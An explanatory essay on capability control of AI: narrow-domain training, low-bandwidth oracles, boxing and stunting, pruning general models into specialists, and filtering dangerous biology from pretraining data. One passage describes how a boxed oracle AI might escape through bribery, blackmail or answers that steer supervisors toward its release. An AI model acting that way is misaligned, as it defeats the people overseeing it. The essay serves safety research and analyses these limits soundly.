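# Can AI capability be restrained by limiting a model's domains and bandwidth?

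## What would be limited, and what is the limit meant to prevent?

Capability control is an approach to AI safety that restricts what an AI system can do. The EA Forum's *Capability control method*, a reference page on an effective altruism discussion site, contrasts it with methods that try to restrict what the system wants to do. A developer could train a model on a single subject, such as chess or protein chemistry, expecting it to stay incompetent at everything else. Or an operator could limit a system's output, to as little as one "yes" or "no" per question, expecting that it could then do little damage. Both plans are attractive partly because they don't require anyone to give a machine the right goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

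### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers that do arithmetic on the input. The input is text cut into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or, in models that also handle pictures, a patch of an image. The output is a probability for every token that might come next. After "the kettle is", a reasonable model gives "boiling" a much higher probability than "Tuesday". Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so the model writes one token at a time.

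During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run the network on a very large dataset and repeatedly adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, processed on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, chosen set of data. The report's example is a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images.

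Researchers track progress with the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Both are measured on a particular body of text, so a low perplexity on chemistry papers doesn't show that the model predicts contracts well. It is also only indirect evidence that the model can solve a chemistry problem.

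A domain is a subject or type of task, such as chess, protein structure or law. A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, video, sound or a robot's actions. A model trained on transcripts, diagrams and films of chess games uses several modalities within one domain. A model that reads only text still covers thousands of domains, because people have written about almost everything. Limiting each model to one modality would therefore leave a text-only model about as broad as before, unless its breadth had depended on training on images.

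A specialist model is built for one domain, while a general model has general capability, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including tasks nobody specifically trained it for. The border between the two is not sharp. Bengio and colleagues give chess playing as an example of narrow AI, yet they count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose. They do so because a model trained to predict protein structure can also be used for other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing ring-shaped peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins).

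### Limits on training, on output and on written reasoning

Discussions of limited AI often run together three restrictions that act at different points.

One restriction is on the training data. In its strictest form, the developer trains a network on a single kind of data, such as records of chess games. A milder form is data filtering, in which the developer collects the usual web text but removes dangerous material, such as papers on dangerous viruses. Bengio and colleagues list removing dangerous knowledge among the ordinary uses of data curation.

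A cap on output applies once the model is in use. It limits output bandwidth, the number of bits a system can send to the outside world per answer or per unit of time. Choosing one answer from a list of $n$ conveys at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a system that may reply only "yes" or "no" conveys at most one bit per question, and one that picks from 1,024 prepared answers conveys at most ten. A free-form answer of a few hundred words can carry thousands of bits. A question-answering system restricted to a short fixed list of answers is usually called a low-bandwidth oracle.

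Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An operator could limit this written reasoning by forbidding it or by capping it at, say, fifty tokens. Bengio and colleagues use a riddle to show the difference between answering with and without it. The riddle describes a thing that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system that replied at once gave "sugar cube" and then gave strained explanations of how each line fit. A system that first wrote out its reasoning considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, dropped the pencil and the candle because neither height nor drowning is essential to them, and settled on the coffee bean. This single riddle, chosen as an illustration, shows what written reasoning is but not how much it helps.

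A model produces written reasoning token by token, as it does any other output, but an operator can keep that reasoning from leaving the machine. A one-bit cap on the final answer therefore still allows a million tokens of working beforehand. Banning written steps doesn't stop all intermediate work either, because some of it is latent reasoning, which the network carries in its internal numbers and never writes out.

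The restrictions also differ in what someone would have to change to undo them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Training data shape the model's weights. A cap on output is normally part of the surrounding system, so whoever runs that system can raise the cap without changing the weights.

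### Capability, knowledge and influence

Capability is what a system can work out. Knowledge is the facts it has from its training data or from material it is given. Influence is what it can change in the world. People who call an AI "powerful" tend to mean all three at once, but a limit can reduce one without changing the others.

A chess program that beats every human player is extremely capable at chess but has no general capability, because it can only take in a board position and output a move. Capping its output would hardly weaken it. A typical position offers a few dozen legal moves, so each move carries around five bits, and five bits per move is enough to defeat a world champion. The program's influence depends on where its moves go. On a phone they only change a picture of a board, but they would move money if somebody connected the program to an account that bets on games.

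A system that answers only yes or no has very little bandwidth, but the model behind it can still be a general one with an expert's command of every science. The restriction doesn't reduce what that model can work out. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), developers can turn essentially any type of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) into an oracle by constraining its interaction with the world. This is possible only because the constraint leaves the system's internal workings unchanged. Nearly any problem can also be put as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a proof holds, whether a bridge will stand, or whether a compound binds to a receptor.

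*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) conflates limiting capability with limiting impact when it describes the yes-or-no strategy as minimising an AI's potential impact by limiting it to one capability. Answering arbitrary questions correctly with "true" or "false" would require about as much general capability as anyone has imagined for a machine. The claim about impact is more plausible. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) explains that an oracle can affect the world only through its user, and a shorter answer gives it less scope to influence that user.

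An oracle could still escape by manipulating its user. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) lists ways a skilled oracle might gain more control from its supervisors, including bribery, blackmail and answers that subtly steer events towards its release. It also mentions informal role-playing experiments in which the person playing the oracle persuaded the supervisor surprisingly often. Most of these methods require sentences, though, so they would be hard to use if the oracle could give only one bit per question.

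A model can also have less knowledge without being less capable. A model trained without the virology literature lacks the facts in it. But if the model learned from other material how to read and draw inferences, it may still be able to reason about a virology paper that a user pastes in or a search tool fetches.

Which of these reductions matters depends on the harm to be prevented. If the worry is that a chatbot will talk a novice through making a pathogen, removing the relevant knowledge might be enough, and a limit on training data at least targets that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out the possibility of such help. Cyberattacks are harder to prevent this way. Bengio and colleagues also describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in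 real software. The skill involved is close to ordinary programming, so a developer who wants a model to write good code cannot simply leave the subject out.

Limits can also be meant to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A lack of chemistry knowledge would do little to prevent this. People who propose limits hope either that a narrow model never acquires the planning and deception skills it would need to escape, or that a confined system cannot use them to do so. Sandboxing is a common form of confinement in which engineers cut off a program's access to the internet or to files without changing its abilities.

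### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave capability control its name and its standard list of methods in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which asks how people could control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. John Danaher's 2014 summary for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) explains that Bostrom treats this as a variant of the principal-agent problem. An employer has trouble getting an agent with different interests and better information to act as the employer wishes, and a developer may have the same trouble with an AI. Bostrom groups the possible solutions into capability control and motivation selection. The forum post *Option control* makes much the same distinction, between controlling a system's options and controlling its motivations.

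Boxing and stunting are the capability control methods relevant to limiting domains and bandwidth. Capability control also includes incentive schemes, which reward the AI for cooperating, and tripwires, which shut a project down if the AI crosses some threshold.

Boxing restricts an AI's contact with the outside world, either physically or informationally. Bostrom notes that a physically boxed computer might still generate radio waves by moving electrons around inside its own processors, so the box might need a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks such signals. In the strictest informational box, the AI receives typed questions and can type back only "yes" or "no". Danaher reports that Bostrom is sceptical of informational boxing because the people at the keyboard could be manipulated, though one-word answers would make this harder. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* says that boxing may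 be infeasible for a highly intelligent system but may still help with more limited ones.

Stunting weakens the AI itself. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) summarizes it as running the AI on inferior hardware or data. Bostrom sees a dilemma, because an AI stunted too much is just another dumb piece of software, while one stunted too little overcomes its handicap. The example closest to present proposals is an AI that may process only facts about peptide chemistry. Bostrom doubts that this limit would be dependable, for reasons that Danaher sets out. A data set that looks narrow may contain indirect clues about many other subjects, or be relevant to other fields in ways nobody has noticed. A sufficiently intelligent system might also deduce a good deal by reflection alone.

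Those reasons apply to the machine Bostrom had in mind, which is already superintelligent and is given few facts. Language models, however, get both their knowledge and their ability to reason from training data, so a model trained only on peptide chemistry might never reason well enough to infer the rest of the world from it. Narrow training could therefore limit capability more than stunting seemed likely to in 2014. But nobody may want this limit if it also makes the model bad at peptide chemistry.

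*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, says that boxing and stunting seem mostly to delay the problem, because someone less careful can build an unrestricted system that overtakes the restricted one. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a restricted AI might still be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation.

The argument turned to existing machines after 2022, when DeepMind presented Gato, a single network trained on about 600 tasks in language, images and games. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* observed that Gato was generally worse than single-purpose models, and asked how many tasks a machine must perform to count as generally intelligent. Others expected large models trained on everything to soon replace specialized ones. Proposals to limit each model to one domain respond to that trend. The reasoning is that a model trained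 on fewer domains will develop fewer unplanned abilities.

These proposals rest on two claims. The first is that a model trained on one domain stays narrow. This would be false if a model could learn general skills from narrow data. It would also matter little if a useful specialist needed broad pretraining first, because the model would then have broad capabilities from the start.

The other claim is that a system that can output little can do little. If "do" means "work out", the expert model behind a one-bit channel is a counterexample, and a cap on output could reduce capability only if it also limited the model's written reasoning. If "do" means "change the world", the claim depends on how many questions people ask the system, how freely it can choose among its answers, and what they have agreed to do when the answer is yes.

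## Can a strong specialist model be trained on its own domain alone?

In some domains, a model trained on that domain alone can become better than any person. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, started with the rules of chess and no human games. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these to look ahead and choose a move, and the program plays both sides until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network to better predict which moves the search chose and who won. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better moves to imitate. After nine hours and 44 million games, AlphaZero could beat Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program of the time, winning 155 games and losing six in a 1,000-game match. DeepMind applied the same procedure to Go and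 shogi (Japanese chess) but trained a new network for each, so the chess network can't play Go.

Where there is no game for self-play, a model can learn from a large archive of data instead. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over half a century and placed in a public database, and from much larger collections of protein sequences. DeepMind's weather model GraphCast (2023) learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then feeds its predictions back in until it has a ten-day forecast. It beat the main physics-based forecast of the European weather centre, ECMWF, on about 90% of 1,380 measures. ECMWF has run its own machine-learned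 model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. None of these systems was trained on ordinary prose.

These domains have either a huge stock of good examples or a simulator that easily generates new ones, as the rules of chess do. They also have an undisputed measure of success, such as who won the game, how far each predicted atom lies from its measured position, or how close a forecast came to the actual temperature. And the input contains nearly everything relevant to the answer, as a chess position does. Interpreting a lease, by contrast, requires knowing what a boiler is and why a landlord might want to avoid repairing one. Law also has no simulator, and lawyers routinely disagree about which answer is right.

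Scientists still use specialist models for protein modelling, even though general models have become far stronger. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how an internal, general-purpose research model rewrote the code of more than 30 open-source models that scientists use to predict and design biomolecules. In just under four weeks, it made them about four times as fast on average, but it did not replace them. In earlier work, Claude, Anthropic's family of general models, ran specialist design and prediction models to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, at a cost of up to $10,000 in computing per target. A language model with access to a computer can run a chess engine in much the same way, so it matters little in practice which of the two plays better unaided. A rule that applied to each model separately wouldn't cover what they can do together.

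### A hard skill built from easier ones

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, start from the claim that the most competent system in any particular domain is now a general one. This is a fair description of programming and, as the record below shows, of mathematics, but not of protein prediction. They would like this to change, partly for efficiency and partly for safety, because a narrow system may lack dangerous capabilities that a general one has, and acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills. So they looked for reasons narrow training might fail, using a task simple enough that they could control exactly which skills depended on which.

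The task uses parity, which is whether the number of ones in a set of bits is odd or even. Each input has some control bits followed by a longer string of task bits. Each control bit has its own fixed set of positions in the task string, and no two sets overlap. The correct answer is the parity of all the task bits at the positions belonging to the control bits that are on. Michaud and colleagues call this task compositional multitask sparse parity. They call examples with one control bit on "atomic" and those with several on "composite".

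A small version has two control bits and six task bits. Suppose the first control bit goes with positions 1 and 4, the second with positions 2 and 5, and the task string is 101110.

| Control bits | Positions that count | Values there | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 (even) |
| 01 | 2, 5 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 (odd) |
| 11 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 (odd) |

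Positions 3 and 6 never matter. The network doesn't start out knowing any of this and has to discover from labelled examples which positions go with which control bit. In symbols, if $C$ is the set of control bits that are on and $I_i$ the positions belonging to control bit $i$, the answer is

$$y = \bigoplus_{i \in C} \; \bigoplus_{j \in I_i} x_j$$

where $\oplus$ adds bits and keeps only whether the total is odd. The inner sum is the answer to an atomic task. A network that already has the atomic answers can therefore get the composite one by taking the parity of those, and in the table the parity of 0 and 1 is indeed 1.

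The real experiment had four control bits and 64 task bits. Each atomic task used four task bits, so the composite task with all four control bits on used 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on a mixture of the four atomic tasks and the composite one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them had learned the composite task, most within the first 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, with as many composite examples in each training batch as before. None had learned it after 2 billion examples.

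Parity is unusually hard to learn because finding only some of the relevant positions doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 still does no better than chance, since the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. There are 635,376 ways to choose an atomic task's four positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose the composite task's 16. Training doesn't try these sets one by one, but the difference is a rough indication of how much easier the atomic tasks are. Once a network has learned all four atomic tasks, the composite task is only the parity of their four answers.

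If that is what happens, a network with two hidden layers should have an advantage, because it can work out the atomic answers in one layer and combine them in the next. The two-layer networks did do better. Networks with a single hidden layer of the same width learned the composite task in 19 of 40 cases, and much more slowly. Wider single-layer networks, with about as many weights as the two-layer version, learned it in 16, so size probably doesn't explain the difference. But the explanation is incomplete, because even the single-layer networks did better with the atomic examples than without them, and they have no second layer in which to combine the answers.

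Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know whether real tasks show effects as strong. They point out that self-driving cars do well enough without first being trained on a large body of text. The "broad" training in this experiment also consisted only of the composite task's own components. The result therefore shows that a learner may need the prerequisites of a skill, but not that it needs unrelated material. A developer who knew the prerequisites could include them and leave out the rest.

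This helps explain AlphaZero's success. In self-play, a beginner faces another beginner, so the problems start easy and get harder only as the player improves. A narrow domain is enough if it contains the easy steps. A collection of appeal court judgments probably doesn't contain the easy steps of legal reasoning, because judges write for readers who have spent decades learning what people want and how sentences work. An experiment on parity can't settle how much of this basic knowledge law, medicine or engineering requires, so that has to be tested separately.

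### Cutting a general model down to a specialist

If a model has to learn broadly, a developer might still remove the unwanted breadth afterwards. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons (the units inside a network that each combine many inputs into one number). One could delete the neurons for chemistry and keep the ones for programming. Engineers call such deletion pruning, and normally use it to make models smaller and cheaper. To decide what to delete, Michaud and colleagues gave each neuron a score equal to the change in the model's loss on the wanted task when they removed that neuron:

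$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta) - L(\theta_g^{*})\right]\right|$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of weights and $\theta_g^{*}$ is the same set with neuron $g$ removed. They deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first.

Researchers trained parity networks on two unrelated composite skills, each built on three atomic tasks, then tried to remove one skill and keep the other by pruning neurons. Some neurons mattered for both skills. Pruning soon damaged the skill they wanted to keep, although 1,000 further steps of training on it usually restored it. That is too few steps to learn the skill from scratch, so the pruned network must have retained part of what it had learned about that skill. But even when they pruned as much as they could without permanently losing the first skill, they could often recover some of the unwanted one through further training. The degree of entanglement varied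 between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

A different kind of training helped. They trained the network further on the wanted skill with a penalty added to the loss, called the group lasso:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each term in the penalty is the overall size of the weights attached to one neuron. The penalty discourages keeping many neurons slightly active, so training tends to push whole neurons to zero and concentrate the wanted skill in those that remain. In the paper's detailed example, the researchers could then prune more heavily, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. This is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone hoping to make safe specialists, but the networks had a few hundred neurons at most, and the two skills were separate by design.

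The next comparison used the even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as the narrow task. It tested two forms of pruning against training a small network from scratch and against distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Pruning reached the target accuracy of 97% with fewer neurons and less data. The other methods couldn't reach it consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

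For language models, the narrow task was predicting the next token of Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model from Meta with about a billion weights, and then trained the remainder on Python. They compared the results with models of the same design, in nine sizes, trained only on Python, and with models trained to imitate a Llama model eight times as large as the original. For a given size and amount of Python data, the pruned models had a much lower loss than either. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative because they didn't tune the training settings. The comparison also counts only the data used after pruning, which leaves out Meta's enormous general training. The result favors pruning over training from scratch for someone who already has a general model, but it doesn't help a regulator who would prefer the general model not to exist.

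They also found that it hardly mattered which parts they removed. After losing half its neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers, a model stripped of the parts scored as least useful recovered to its original Python loss of about 1.3, a perplexity of 3.7. A model that had lost randomly chosen parts recovered to 1.301. This fits the idea that knowledge of Python is spread through the whole network, but the scoring method may also partly explain it. Measuring every score properly would have taken too long, so they used a quick estimate. For the channels between layers, that estimate had almost no correlation with the true scores (0.05, against 0.80 for neurons), so the choice of which channels to remove was not far from random.

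Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, which they list as a limitation. They therefore have no results on what the models could no longer do, which matters most for safety. A pruned model might have lost its knowledge of chemistry, or might keep it in a damaged form that a little retraining could restore, as often happened with the unwanted parity skill. Data filtering tries to avoid this problem by never teaching the model chemistry, but it has other problems.

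The paper ends by describing two possibilities for how a general model works. It may be a very large collection of separate circuits, each good for one kind of task. If so, it should be possible in principle to move the relevant circuits into a small model and get an equally strong specialist. Or the general model's intelligence may come mostly from a single algorithm that it applies to everything. A specialist as good as the general model would then need that algorithm too, and only its knowledge would be narrow.

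### Mathematics, from specialists to general models

Mathematics is a good domain for comparing how the two kinds of system have performed. A computer can check a proof, so success is as clear as in chess, but a proof may draw on ideas from anywhere in mathematics.

In January 2024 the leading system for school-level competition geometry was a specialist, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. It contained a small language model trained only on 100 million artificially generated geometry examples, with no ordinary text. The model suggested additions to a diagram, such as an extra point or line, and a separate program applied fixed rules to work out everything that followed. Together they solved 25 of 30 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, about as many as an average gold medallist would solve.

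AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced that July, was already less purely a specialist. It searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and it improved by trial and error using the AlphaZero algorithm. But it started from a pretrained language model, and DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean for it to practice on. AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and some of the solutions took up to three days.

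General language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in English, within the time limit for human contestants. OpenAI described its model as a general-purpose reasoner that it had not built for the contest. Google's model was a version of Gemini, also a general model, but with additional training in multi-step reasoning and access to a selected collection of worked solutions. Aristotle, a specialist system from the company Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, matched them by also solving five.

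DeepMind's AlphaEvolve falls somewhere in between. A general language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic scorer ranks the results, and the best versions go back to the model for more changes. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and equalled it on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results, which suggests that AlphaEvolve's achievement was mostly in covering so many areas.

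By the middle of 2026, general models were settling questions that experts had failed to answer for decades. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the start to May, when an OpenAI language model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was more than 50 years old, and that OpenAI timed the proof to coincide with the model's full public release. GPT-6 Astra, also a public model, followed in September, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists new results from it in six fields, including group theory, cryptography and high-dimensional geometry. On November 17, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reported two results in theoretical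 physics from Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released to the public that month.

These are the clearest cases, because anyone can use the models and see that they also draft letters and explain tax rules. The most famous results mainly came from models that only their makers can use, so their classification is less certain. OpenAI credited an internal model with its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory. One of them refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The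 next day, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave its own refutation, found by what the company calls "an internal research Claude model".

Claude models are general-purpose, and Anthropic described the internal model that sped up the protein software in September the same way. A Claude trained on mathematics alone therefore seems unlikely, though a research version could have had a great deal of extra mathematical training that the public never sees. OpenAI's results, which range from harmonic analysis to particle physics in a single announcement, also don't look like the work of several narrow systems. But they all fall within the mathematical sciences, so they don't establish that the work came from a general-purpose model.

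The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, also involved a person. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20 and said he had discovered it "working with Claude" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). Earlier in the year, an unreleased research Claude had attempted the whole problem and failed. According to Anthropic, it produced a lesser result along the way, which Alpöge and a colleague then examined. The final proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct, after several independently written checking programs accepted it. Those checkers are very narrow and can't find proofs, but nobody would have trusted a proof this long without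 them.

General systems caught up with the specialists in 2025 and have since produced the major results. That doesn't show that breadth made them good at mathematics. The companies that build general models also have the most computing power and spend most of it on these models, and they train them heavily on mathematics because a computer can mark the answers. A fair test would give a mathematics-only model the same computing power and the same kind of training, but none of these announcements includes such a test.

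The mathematics-only model may lose if it is trained on too narrow a range of mathematics. In an interview that Williams quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unconnected areas. A model trained only on number theory would be poorly equipped to find such a connection. Tao's remark gives no reason to think the model would also need to learn unrelated subjects such as cooking.

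Broad training may also produce less general capability than the theorems suggest. Williams considers the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The black-hole results and the faster protein software are weak evidence against this, because theoretical physics is mostly mathematics and speeding up software is coding.

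## Does leaving a subject out of training keep the ability out?

Leaving a subject out of a model's training text keeps an ability out only if the model can't acquire that ability from the text that remains. Much of chemistry consists of facts that rarely appear elsewhere, such as the boiling points of obscure solvents. But a chemist also does arithmetic, reads carefully and checks each step before taking the next, and a model can practise all of that on tax guidance or detective stories. Researchers use the term "transfer" for the effect of training in one subject on performance in another. Transfer can be positive, zero or negative, and filtering out a subject achieves less when transfer from the remaining subjects is more positive.

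### How far training in one subject spreads

Researchers have studied computer code the most, because developers suspected early on that it improved models' general reasoning. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion weights with and without code in the pretraining data. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These gains are relative to the text-only models, so a reasoning score of 50 would have risen to about 54 at most.

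Such comparisons are inherently difficult because adding code either replaces some of the prose or increases the total amount of training data. Jackson Petty and colleagues tested both setups the same year. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks that need a structured answer, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula, but it could hurt performance on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or facts about the world. The two studies disagree about how code affects knowledge, perhaps because they used different mixtures and tests, but both found that code helped with some kinds of reasoning.

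*Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) found that training code-focused models on text about software improved their general language understanding. However, pretraining from scratch on such text still gave worse results than starting from an existing language model.

In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had gained little in other subjects. The researchers then gave one general model, Qwen3-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba, further training on mathematics alone, using two different methods. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more probable. This improved the model's results in other subjects too. The other method, training the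 model to imitate worked solutions, often made its results in other subjects worse. Since both methods used mathematics, the difference must have come from the method.

Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues got a more mixed result, also in 2025, using 92,000 problems from six domains. Models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science through reinforcement learning on other domains, but improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when the training included them. They link this to pretraining, since web text contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science but few logic puzzles.

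If they are right, reinforcement learning may mostly bring out skills that a model already has. Rulin Shao and colleagues found odd evidence for this in 2025 when they rewarded a Qwen model at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Yang Yue and colleagues found that a model without the extra training could often solve as many problems as its trained version, and even more, if both got enough attempts at each problem. But a team at Nvidia trained for much longer and reported solutions to problems that the original model never solved in any number of attempts. The question is still open, and all these runs were tiny compared with those that must have produced this year's mathematical results.

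All of these reinforcement learning experiments started from models pretrained on a broad range of text. They suggest that a developer who trains such a model to reason better in one subject can't count on the improvement staying within that subject. They don't show that a model trained only on mathematics would be competent at law.

### Learning language from brackets and piano music

Transfer can also come from data with no subject. In 2020, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky at Stanford trained small networks on piano music, written as sequences of notes. They then trained the networks on Spanish, changing only the numbers that represent individual words. These networks, and others first trained on Java code, predicted Spanish better than networks first trained on random sequences.

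Michael Hu and colleagues at New York University tried a tidier version in 2025 with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One example is strings of brackets in which every opening bracket is eventually closed by one of the same kind. A model with a billion weights, trained briefly on such strings and then on ordinary text, reached the same loss as one trained only on ordinary text while using 33% fewer tokens. Parts of the network that developed during the bracket training remained important when the model later handled grammar. In 2026 Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple local rules. Starting with about 164 million tokens of these grids improved later language modeling by up to 6%, and helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

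Training on brackets can help a network with language because both require looking back for a matching item. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the opening bracket that still lacks a partner. Making a verb agree with a subject twenty words earlier takes much the same operation. Filtering out subject areas can't remove this operation, because it isn't specific to any of them. But no network learned Spanish words from piano music. The words and facts had to come from Spanish text, and data filtering targets facts.

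### Filtering whole documents

A filter has to sort hundreds of millions of documents by whether they belong to the unwanted subject. The most detailed public account of how to do this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly. The goal was a model that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons but was otherwise normal.

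The researchers used an existing language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this search and were not checked further. A small language model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on labeled examples, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain unwanted material. The researchers replaced documents that scored above a threshold with harmless ones, so that the total amount of text stayed the same. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

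The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every document with enough of the listed terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. That must have included a lot of harmless biology, but O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. They then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters.

The effect was hard to measure with the usual test, WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about facts that experts consider close to dangerous work but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance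 on that version. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training.

The models' other abilities showed no visible loss in tests of 53 non-biological school and university subjects, reading, and everyday physical common sense. These tests are fairly coarse, and O'Brien and colleagues say that removing so much text may have had effects that standard benchmarks miss.

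The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject. They withstood further training on up to about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it soon undid the suppression in models that had learned the material first. This difference is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the facts, rather than having them suppressed. The researchers admit that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, but they expect good material on the subject to be harder to get than the computing power.

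Anthropic's own experiment had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and again trained from scratch. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the filter took away a third of what the model knew beyond guessing:

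$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

Scores on prose, code and harmless chemistry and biology didn't drop noticeably, and those on mathematics were too noisy to say much about. But the model knew little about weapons to begin with, scoring only 8.7 points above guessing, so the result gives little idea of what the same filter would do to a strong model.

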